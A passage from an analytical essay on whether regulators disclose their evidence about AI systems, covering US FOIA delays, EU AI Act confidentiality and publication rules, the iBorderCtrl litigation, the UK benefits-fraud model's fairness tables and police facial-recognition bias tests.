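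The cyber director's office is much smaller, and its backlog has shrunk. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2025) reported 280 overdue requests and 33 processed in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. At that rate, clearing them would have taken more than two years, even if no more arrived. A year later, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported 144 overdue requests and 110 processed, so clearing the backlog would have taken about four months. The office's complaint in August about limited resources was therefore believable. But four months is still long enough for a developer to release a new model and begin replacing it, and giving one group priority makes everyone else wait longer.

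How much a delay reduces the value of evidence depends on what someone wants to do with it. Suppose the hospital whose patients may be getting 500 dangerous answers a month from a chatbot waits 171 days for the regulator's test results before blocking it. At that rate, patients would get about 2,800 dangerous answers during the wait. By then the company may have replaced the model, and the results may not apply to the new one. A statistician who wants to know whether the regulator's method works could use the same results for years, because the regulator will probably use the method again.

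EPIC waited three years and nine months for the report it had requested. By 2020, the report's statement that no federal law enforcement agency was using true predictive policing software as of 2014 was mostly of historical interest. Its warning about biased data was still relevant, but any court or police force that had adopted these tools during the wait had done so without seeing it.

Agencies have started to use AI to search for records, which might shorten the wait. Adam Marshall, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute article and has worked on FOIA requests for journalists as a lawyer for more than a decade, sees little risk in letting AI acknowledge requests or remove duplicate documents. He is more worried about the decisions at the core of FOIA, and wants agencies to test whether the tools produce faster answers. Faster searching would not have helped Protect Democracy much,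 because the government found the 60 pages within three months and the remaining dispute is over whether it must release them.

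## What European Union law requires authorities to disclose or keep secret

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets authorities demand documents, data and sometimes source code from AI companies, but requires the authorities to publish very little of what they learn. Anyone who wants the rest must request it under a separate law on access to documents. The EU's courts have interpreted that law cautiously when the documents come from an investigation.

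National regulators called market surveillance authorities supervise most "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending or policing. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the AI Office now also supervises many products built on those models. The amended rules divide information roughly like this:

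| Information | Who gets it | Must anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of a high-risk system | Everyone, except for police, migration and border uses | Yes |
| Report of a serious incident | The authority in charge, then the Commission | No |
| Documentation for a high-risk system | The authority in charge, and equality bodies on request | No |
| Results of the AI Office's tests on a general-purpose model | The AI Office | No |
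| File in a case that may lead to a fine | The accused company in part, its outside advisers almost in full | No |
| AI Office's final decision on an AI system | Everyone, minus confidential parts | Yes |
| Commission's final decision on a general-purpose model | The company | No |

### The public database

A provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must register most kinds of high-risk system in a publicly searchable EU database before selling them. The entry gives the system's purpose, a basic description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is on sale, and the instructions for use. A public body that uses the system must add a summary of its own assessment of how the system affects people's rights.

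A rejected job applicant could therefore find out that the hiring tool exists and what information it uses. But the vendor writes the tool's database entry, which has no field for an authority's findings. If a regulator recalled the tool, the entry would change to "recalled" without giving the reason.

AI systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Even there, the provider does not have to describe the system's data or how it works. Police have a good reason to hide how a tool detects forged passports, since forgers would study that information. But this hardly justifies hiding the tool's existence and general purpose, which the public part of the database also omits.

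Providers must register a system used in one of the listed areas even if they decide it is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed to drop this requirement, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, kept it as crucial for "public accountability" and reduced what the entry must contain. According to the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, providers must still name the exemption they rely on, but they no longer submit a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where the system is available. They must show their full assessment to a national authority that asks for it, but the public cannot tell from the entry whether the exemption is justified.

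The database will probably continue to contain little for a while. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Incident reports and equality bodies

A provider must tell the authorities when its high-risk system has caused, or probably caused, serious harm. It normally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, but only ten if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. It must also report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the hiring vendor would have to report itself if it discovered that its tool illegally rejected older people. The vendor would then have to inform the authority before altering the tool in a way that might affect the investigation.

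The report goes to the market surveillance authority, which notifies the Commission. For products that the AI Office supervises, the company reports to that office instead. The reporting article doesn't require anyone to publish even a summary, so an employer that uses the same tool in another country might hear nothing until a regulator acts.

Market surveillance authorities can also inspect a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted other methods. If they find a violation that the company doesn't fix, they can restrict the system. They must then send the details, including the company's arguments, to the Commission and the other 26 member states, even if the public gets only a press release.

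Article 77 gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a right to see documentation. They could originally request it from the provider, but since the Omnibus they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must supply it without undue delay and get it from the company if necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test and can take part in it.

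This lets a second body with a different job read the hiring analysis. An authority that checked the tool mainly for technical faults might miss the comparison between senior and junior posts, while an equality body would probably look for it. But the equality body now depends on the authority whose work it may be questioning. The official text on EUR-Lex reduces this problem by preserving any power such bodies have under other laws to approach companies directly.

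### Article 78 and its five interests

Everyone who applies the Act has to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, a copy of the provision on a nonprofit's website, lists five interests that this duty protects in particular:

- business secrets and intellectual property, including source code
- inspections, investigations and audits
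- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The duty of confidentiality covers information that an authority has "obtained". That clearly includes a vendor's code and the 10,000 job applications, but it less naturally describes the authority's own conclusion that the tool rejects 70% of older applicants. The vendor could reply that the percentage reveals something about its private records. An authority might also want to withhold the figure until its investigation ended, whereas the code would stay secret even after the case closed.

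Article 78 may protect companies less than they expect, because it requires authorities to keep information confidential "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes laws on access to documents. It also exempts cases covered by the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, one of which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. However, the article does not require authorities to weigh the public interest each time they withhold information, and officials take less risk by withholding it than by publishing it.

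Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess a risk or use their powers. They must protect the data against hackers and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deletion protects the job applicants, because their records can no longer leak from the authority's servers, but it also makes the analysis harder to check later. Suppose the authority closes its case in March, deletes the 10,000 records in April, and a statistician asks in June whether it analysed senior and junior posts separately. If it did not, nobody can do that analysis from the authority's files any more.

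An authority could avoid this by producing detailed totals before it deletes the records. It could also argue that it still needs the data for as long as the vendor can appeal. But under a rule requiring authorities to release withheld evidence after three years, they would often have nothing left to release unless the law also changed the duty to delete records.

The most important limit on secrecy is paragraph 4 of Article 78, which states that the confidentiality rules do not affect authorities' rights or obligations regarding "the dissemination of warnings". If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about mixing medicines, its developer could not use those rules to stop an authority from telling patients which version to avoid.

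The paragraph preserves powers to warn that exist elsewhere and creates no new duty. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance is one source of such powers. It requires authorities to work with a high level of transparency and make available any information they consider relevant to protecting users. This is close to a duty to publish, though the authority decides what is relevant. The Omnibus applies this requirement to the AI Office when it supervises AI systems. The Act's articles on general-purpose models apply the procedural rights that the 2019 regulation gives companies, but not this requirement.

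### Testing a general-purpose model

The AI Office can compel developers to share information and give access to their models, whereas AI safety institutes usually depend on developers' goodwill. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a company to provide the documentation the Act makes it keep, along with any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

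*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission first issues a decision stating what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer doesn't see the test questions and the Commission can reuse them.

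Outside experts may run the tests on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests and keep business secrets, and the company can object to the choice. These safeguards are better than those in many voluntary reviews. But the Commission chooses the experts, who run tests for it and do not review its conclusions. The procedure does not require anyone to tell the public whether those conclusions are correct.

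Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation requires the AI Office to publish the results of an evaluation. If its testers found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the Commission would have to tell the developer before fining it. The Commission could largely decide for itself whether to tell anyone else.

### How the company sees the evidence

A developer has the right to see the Commission's file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, which explain what the Commission thinks the developer did wrong. The developer then has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting documents. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market earlier, even before it opens formal proceedings, if the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer broke the law.

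If the preliminary findings rely on an internal report from a rival developer, the accused company receives the report with the rival's secrets blacked out. It may also name a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company to read the whole file unredacted, possibly only on the Commission's premises. These experts cannot pass on what they read, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end.

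If an expert reading the full report finds that the rival tested an old version of the model, she cannot simply tell her client. She can ask, within a week of getting access, for a version the client may see. The Commission will grant this only in exceptional cases, when the client could not properly defend itself without it. In rare cases the Commission may withhold a document even from the outside advisers, if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence.

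This is layered disclosure with binding rules, and it protects trade secrets well. It could also protect test questions, because an outside expert could check them for mistakes without the developer's engineers reading them, but only if the questions are in the part of the file the expert can see. They may not be, because the right of access excludes the internal documents of the Commission, national authorities and the Act's scientific panel.

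That exclusion protects frank discussion, but it can put the company at a disadvantage. Under the regulation, nothing prevents the Commission from using information it needs to prove a violation. The Commission can therefore give the company an official's memo that supports the accusation without having to hand over one in which a colleague doubted the test. The Court of Justice might still find the weakness, because it can review the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

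Under the regulation, the Commission can require a company that claims a document is confidential to justify the claim for each document or part of one, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each piece of information it has removed. The result resembles a Vaughn index, except that the company writes it, long before anyone goes to court. If the company fails to do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

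The Commission can also release contested information when there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must first warn the person who claimed confidentiality, who has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a decision that gives its reasons and sets a release date at least a week later. The provision does not define an overriding interest or restrict who can receive the information to the accused company, so the Commission could perhaps use it to explain an urgent danger to the public. With so little time, a company would probably have to ask a court to block the release.

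The accused company may use the documents in the file only in the case itself and in related proceedings under the Act, so it cannot publish them to defend itself. A developer that thinks the Commission misread a test could say so publicly only without showing the test, much as Ferguson could not fully explain his objections to the Snap complaint.

### Which decisions the AI Office must publish

The implementing regulation contains no article on publishing decisions. The Commission can ask people to mark the parts of a decision that they consider confidential, so it evidently expects to show some decisions to others, but no rule obliges it to. The Act's own articles on general-purpose models do not require publication either, and provide only that information about fines should go to the AI Board, where the member states sit, "as appropriate".

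The Omnibus added a publication duty for AI systems. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75d*, the AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and on commitments that companies make to settle a case. The public version must name the parties and state the decision's main content and any penalty, while protecting confidential information.

This duty covers products a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The EU has designated Snapchat as one of these platforms, so the AI Office would have to publish a decision if it found that My AI broke the Act. If it only opened an investigation, it would have to notify only Snap. European law therefore does not require an announcement at the stage when the FTC made its accusation, but it does guarantee some explanation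 at the end.

The dividing line produces odd results. Suppose a company sells a chatbot built on its own model, and the AI Office finds one violation in the chatbot and another in the model. The Office must publish its decision on the chatbot but could withhold its decision on the model, even though the model's flaw might affect hundreds of other companies' products. The duty to publish also wouldn't cover the hiring tool if an independent vendor built it, because a national authority would handle that case. The Act's procedure for national authorities has no matching rule, although national law may supply one.

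Lawmakers had a model for Article 75d in Article 80 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Article 80 uses nearly the same words to require the Commission to publish its decisions, but it also covers emergency measures, which Article 75d does not. The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to publish assessments of the risks they create and the results of independent audits. Vetted researchers can demand some of the platforms' data under that law, but the AI Act gives them no comparable right.

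The gap for general-purpose models may matter mainly when the Commission closes a case without a fine. In 2006, in a case about a cartel of Austrian banks, the EU's General Court said that institutions may normally publish their decisions when no rule orders or forbids it, as long as they respect professional secrecy. The Commission will probably want to publicise its first large fine against an AI developer, but it has less reason to publicise a case that it closes without one. Article 75d seems to cover such closures for AI systems, so outsiders could read why the AI Office closed a case, but they have no such assurance for general-purpose models.

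Decisions can still be published late, because Article 75d sets no deadline and companies argue over redactions. The Commission released the public version of its 2017 decision against Google about six months after the fine. It was more than 200 pages long, and readers learned far more from it than from the FTC's short statement on Google.

### Asking for the evidence

Any EU citizen or resident who wants more than the AI Office has published can request documents that the Commission holds under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA. They don't have to give a reason. A request about the hiring tool would usually go to a national authority instead, under national law.

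The Commission has 15 working days to reply to a request for documents and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, with the same time limits, and can then sue in the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The judges can read the disputed document without showing it to the requester. Complaining to the Ombudsman is free, but she can only recommend disclosure. In 2023 she told the European Parliament that the Commission's delays in handling these requests were systemic and amounted to maladministration.

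The regulation has three groups of exceptions:

- The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or personal privacy. No public interest, however strong, can override these grounds.
- It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, or inspections and investigations, unless an overriding public interest requires release.
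- Internal documents get protection only if release would *seriously* undermine decision-making, and an overriding public interest can defeat this exception too.

If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission has to release the rest. An exception lasts only as long as the reason for it, and normally no longer than 30 years, though exceptions for privacy and commercial interests can last longer.

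If a hospital asked for the AI Office's tests of a medical chatbot, the AI Office would probably cite commercial interests and, if a case was open, its investigation. The hospital could answer that patients are already getting dangerous advice. EU courts have normally required a specific argument like this rather than a general appeal to transparency. The hospital would also have a better chance if it asked only for the error rate and the test conditions, which contain few secrets. But if the AI Office thought the danger came from a hostile government's tampering, it could invoke public security, and the hospital's argument would not count.

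The bigger obstacle is that the courts let the Commission presume, for some kinds of file, that release would do harm, and refuse all of it. Normally the Commission has to examine each document and explain how releasing it would do harm. The Court of Justice accepted the presumption for cartel investigations in 2014, when the energy company EnBW wanted the Commission's files so that it could seek damages from a cartel. The judges reasoned that competition law had its own detailed rules about who may see the file, and that outsiders should not be able to bypass them with a document request. A requester can try to rebut the presumption for a particular document, but that is hard without having read it. The investigation can also stay protected after the Commission's decision, until the courts have finished with the case.

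The Commission now has similar rules for cases against AI developers. It could argue that because the implementing regulation gives only the accused company and its advisers access to the file, there should be a presumption against disclosing it to anyone else. This argument has a fair chance of success. If it succeeds, rules designed to protect companies' right of defence will also make it harder for the public to check the Commission.

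In 2018 the Court of Justice refused to apply the presumption of confidentiality to the Commission's studies of the likely effects of proposed laws, in a case brought by the environmental group ClientEarth. The evidence for a proposed AI law should therefore be easier to get than the evidence against a company. In 2020 the court let the European Medicines Agency release most of a company's report on a clinical trial, over the company's objections. It held that the agency did not have to presume such reports were confidential, and that a company must show how releasing particular passages would harm it.

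Test results for an AI model resemble that trial report because both record how a product performed and whom it might harm. But the medicines agency held the report because a company wanted permission to sell a drug, not because anyone suspected the company of breaking the law. Requesters would therefore have a stronger case for seeing test results if the AI Office tested models routinely, as the medicines agency reviews drugs, than if the results came from an investigation that could end in a fine.

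As under FOIA, the document must also exist. In May 2025 the General Court ruled for *The New York Times*, which had asked for text messages about vaccines between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had said it held no such messages, but the court found that it had not plausibly explained why. If the AI Office made an important decision after exchanging texts with a developer, it would have to search properly for them before saying it had no records.

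### The lie detector at the border

The best-known European dispute about access to documents on an AI system concerns iBorderCtrl, a research project to which the EU gave about €4.5 million. The money was to develop, among other things, a computer-generated border guard that questioned travellers through a webcam and software that looked for signs of lying in their faces. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, doubted that this was scientifically sound or legal. In 2018 he asked the EU's research agency for documents about the project's approval, its results, and the ethical and legal assessments. The agency released some material and withheld most of the rest, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

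In *Breyer v REA* (2021), the General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal to release documents. The agency had not dealt with some of the documents Breyer requested. It should also have released passages that did not reveal the participants' own know-how, including general discussion of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection, but it could withhold passages about the specific technology.

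Breyer argued that the public interest should override the commercial one. The judges accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money, but they thought the participants' duty to publicise their results would serve this interest well enough. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023.

The ruling is reasonable about know-how but less convincing about public debate, because it relies on the developers of a disputed technology to inform the public. They may publish the accuracy figures and leave out an ethics adviser's doubts. A debate about funding would also come too late if it had to wait until the project had spent the money.

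The public interest in disclosure would be stronger for a product already in use than it was in Breyer's case, which concerned a research project rather than a system that was turning travellers away. But if the documents came from an enforcement case, the Commission could cite the need to protect its investigation, as well as commercial interests, as grounds for refusal. If a government deployed a border lie detector today, the system would be registered in the secure, non-public section of the AI Act's database, so people seeking documents about it might not know what to request.

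### Explanations for individuals

People can sometimes learn more about an AI system by using their right under EU privacy law to see their personal data. A reporter for The Intercept did this after she tried the iBorderCtrl lie detector in 2019 and did not learn how she had scored. She found that the system had classed four of her 16 truthful answers as lies.

The Court of Justice strengthened this right in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit-scoring case that Margoni and King rely on. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had produced the assessment, and the firm claimed trade secrecy. The court ruled that such customers are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the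 result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system the right to an explanation from whoever used it, unless another EU law already gives them that right. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer what role the hiring tool played and what the main reasons for the decision were.

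People can use these rights to get explanations from the company or the employer, but not to obtain the regulator's analysis. Each explanation also covers only one person's case. An applicant might learn that a two-year gap in her employment had counted against her, but not whether the tool rejects 70% of older people. An equality body that collected several hundred explanations could begin to see a pattern, but it would still need the vendor's records to know whether the people who had asked for explanations were typical.

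## Whether publication exposes errors in official analyses

Supporters of publication by default expect outsiders to find mistakes that a regulator's own staff missed. Some of the best evidence comes from Britain, where campaigners and journalists have studied the government's tests of two AI systems, one that looks for benefit fraud and one that matches faces for the police. Public bodies used these systems themselves, so the government, unlike a regulator that has accused a company, had a reason to play down any harm.

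### One headline, two fraud models

Suppose a welfare agency announces that its fraud model flags people in group A twice as often as people in group B. The full figures look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual fraud cases | 100 | 50 |
| People the model flags | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 50 | 25 |
| Honest people | 900 | 950 |
| Honest people the model flags | 50 (5.6%) | 25 (2.6%) |

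The agency can defend the model as equally accurate for both groups, because in each one half of its flags are correct and it catches half of the fraud. But an honest person in group A is about twice as likely to be flagged. The model flags 10% of group A and half of those flags are wrong, so it wrongly flags 5% of the group. Since 90% of the group is honest, an honest person's risk is 5 in 90, or about 5.6%. In group B, where the model flags 5% and 95% are honest, the same calculation gives about 2.6%. When fraud is more common in one group, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise the accuracy of its flags, the share of fraud it catches and the risk to honest people, so somebody has to decide which of these matters most.

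Suppose instead that group A has only 50 fraud cases and the model finds 25 of them, and nothing else changes. The agency's headline would stay the same, since the model still flags 100 people in A and 50 in B. But only a quarter of the flags in A would be correct, and the model would wrongly flag 75 of the 950 honest people there, or 7.9%. This model is worse at identifying fraud in group A. Readers couldn't distinguish it from the first model without knowing how many flags were correct, and an estimate of how common fraud is in each group would also help.

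### What the benefits department said and what it released

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model of this kind for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Claimants may wait up to six weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. Since May 2022 the model has scored these requests for fraud risk, and staff review the high-risk ones before deciding whether to pay.

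In October 2023 a minister, Mims Davies, told Parliament that the DWP "always ensures appropriate safeguards are in place" when it uses data, according to Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*. Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, had complained in 2022 that the DWP's checks for unfair effects were inconclusive and unpublished. The department then promised to publish its fairness analyses in its next annual accounts, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* records. The accounts, published in July 2024, said only that the results presented no "immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact". The DWP withheld the results themselves because they might help fraudsters understand the model, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions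 about AI and automation unanswered*.

People who wanted more had to use the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. The authority normally has 20 working days to reply. The DWP mostly relied on section 31, which exempts information whose release would harm law enforcement. An authority using this exemption must also weigh the public interest in releasing the information. A requester can ask the authority to review a refusal and then complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, so a British requester can sometimes win without a lawsuit.

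Currie and Spring studied 51 requests to the DWP about automated fraud detection, the earliest from 2018. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the commissioner. People who accepted a refusal did not get the same documents. The department released one risk assessment three times, and the third version had far fewer redactions than the first.

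The DWP completed its fairness analysis in February 2024 and then turned down two requests for analyses of this kind, but in August it released a redacted copy to another requester. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* identifies the recipient as the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The 11 pages reported statistically significant differences for every characteristic the DWP had analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

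The DWP still concluded that there were no immediate concerns, mainly because a member of staff makes every decision. Its public statement had therefore matched its internal conclusion, and Davies had spoken about safeguards without claiming that the model treated everyone alike. But a reader of the accounts was unlikely to guess that every comparison had shown a difference. The redactions also hid which age groups the model picked out, and whether it referred disabled people more or less often than others.

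### Checking the tables

In July 2025 the DWP published much of what it had blacked out. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred different groups to staff, and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused the payment. A figure of 1 means that the two groups fared the same:

| Group, and the group it is compared with | Referrals | Correct referrals |
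|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65, with aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness, with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The nationality figures closely resemble the first invented model. The DWP's model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its referrals were about equally accurate for both groups. The DWP did not publish how likely honest claimants were to face an unnecessary check, but readers can estimate it. Because most claimants in both groups are honest, an honest non-UK national was probably at least 2.2 times as likely as an honest UK national to face one. The typical harm was small, since the median delay for people whom staff then approved was one day.

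The figures for older claimants more closely resemble those of the second invented model. The DWP's model referred older claimants far more often, and a larger share of those referrals were wrong. The DWP acknowledged that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it, but its overall verdict was still "minimal concerns".

The DWP's verdict on couples is harder to accept. It counted the result as good because both ratios were below 1. But if 40% of the model's referrals of single claimants are correct, only about 10% of its referrals of couples are. For every 100 single claimants it refers, 60 of them honest, it would refer 83 from an equally large group of couples, about 75 of them honest. Couples would then face fewer checks overall but more unnecessary ones. This would happen if staff found more than about a fifth of the referrals of single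 claimants to be correct. The published method therefore lets outsiders challenge the department's reasoning, but they would need slightly more data, the percentages behind the ratios, to tell whether couples do face more unnecessary checks.

More seriously, the tables assume that staff decisions are correct. If staff were too suspicious of some claimants and wrongly decided against those the model had flagged, the tables would count the flags as correct. The DWP mixes in requests that the model rated low-risk and does not tell staff which are which, so they cannot copy the model's ratings. But staff could still be biased against the same claimants as the model, and the only way to find out would be to reread a sample of the case files.

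The July 2025 tables also cast doubt on the DWP's earlier reason for secrecy. The department had said that such details would help fraudsters, but a year later it published the figures by age group, so the danger had either passed or never been large. But according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret and now withholds some information it used to disclose.

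Outsiders have used other figures to ask whether the model is worth having. According to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected, while better controls in general prevented much more fraud indirectly. The DWP has not said what the model cost.

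### The police face-matching tests

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month. On December 4, 2025, the Home Office, the interior ministry, published an independent test of the software used for them. The Home Office's own *Summary* (2025) stated that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results.

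The full report, National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives a much clearer idea of the problem. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match was false. The number of false matches depends on the threshold, which is how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match. The table shows how often a search produced at least one false match:

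| Person in the photograph | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At the 0.80 setting, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white woman. The sample included only 60 Black women, so their true rate of false matches could be from about 5% to 15%, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.0% at 0.80.

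A false match puts people in the database at risk, because police might then investigate them. The laboratory therefore also estimated which groups these people would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. White people would make up about 82% of the searches but only 43% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. The real database does not contain equal numbers from each group, so the real imbalance may be different. The laboratory also noted that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias does.

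### Who had not been told

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council first raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

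The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law and hears freedom-of-information complaints, learned of the bias only about a week before the report came out. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The elected commissioners who oversee local police forces were blunter, writing in a joint statement that people had known of the failures for some time without telling the affected communities or leading figures in the field (APCC, 2025). The commissioners knew of no individual whom the bias had harmed, but attributed that to luck.

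So the people running the system did not learn of the bias from publication, since their own testers had found it. Publication gave the official watchdogs a chance to respond, about 15 months late. It also prompted a useful reply from the software's maker, because the report had named the version tested, 5.5. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* includes the company's statement to Biometric Update that later versions were more accurate and much less biased. The current version was 5.9. Readers of the Home Office's summary might have missed this point in the company's favour.

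The public could not learn from the laboratory's published report how police behave when the software gives them a name. The Home Office had said police forces were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias, because officers check every match and look for other evidence. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In November 2026, inspectors with access to police forces reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead to follow up before acting, and that some had relied too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The same month, the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would create an independent watchdog.

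### An official claim that held up

The Home Office also claimed in its summary that, at the setting police used, the software would return the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. The laboratory's results support this. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches and second in two of the other three. In the third, the software could not read the face. It found people from every group almost equally well.

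Readers can learn from the same report that the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Police often start with a blurred picture, so the success rate in real cases is probably lower.

The 99% figure also suggests what threshold the police use, which the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey. The software found 97.4% of people at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If "over 99%" refers to the same measure, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the large differences between groups appear. The Home Office has since bought different software, which it says has settings with no significant variation between groups. It has also published the National Physical Laboratory's test (2025) of that software, so outsiders can check the claim.

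Evidence can also support an official claim without being made public. The IMA, a body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, investigated whether the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a fraud model that discriminated by nationality. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified information from the DWP satisfied the IMA that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The IMA took no further action.

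This is a real check on the department, but it addresses a narrower question than the public tables do. A model that is not given people's nationality can still refer non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often if it uses other information that correlates with nationality. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The tables do not separate EU citizens from other non-UK nationals, so that conclusion may be right, but readers cannot check it.

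### The deleted FTC posts

Outsiders can correct a claim only if they can find out what it was based on. In 2025 the FTC took down at least two posts about harm from AI: the January 2025 staff warning about AI and consumers, and the 2023 post *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI*. The agency gave no explanation, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, which relied on reporting by Wired.

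The 2023 post drew on complaints to the FTC. Its authors acknowledged that they had not investigated whether the complaints matched what AI companies were doing, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Publishes Blog Post Summarizing Consumer Concerns with AI Systems* noted. The January 2025 post relied mostly on the agency's own cases and offered no new data.

After the deletion, readers could not tell whether officials had found the complaints unreliable or disliked the message. The White House had called for a review of earlier FTC investigations that might "unduly burden AI innovation", so a political motive is plausible. But some of the warnings may also have been weak. Because no analysis was on record, the new administration and the old one's supporters had nothing specific to argue over.

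Claims in the January post are easier to check when their evidence is available elsewhere. Anyone can still read the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid and judge the allegations about its use of facial recognition, regardless of what happens to the post. An archived copy of the post also survives, but it contains only what staff wrote, not the evidence they had seen.

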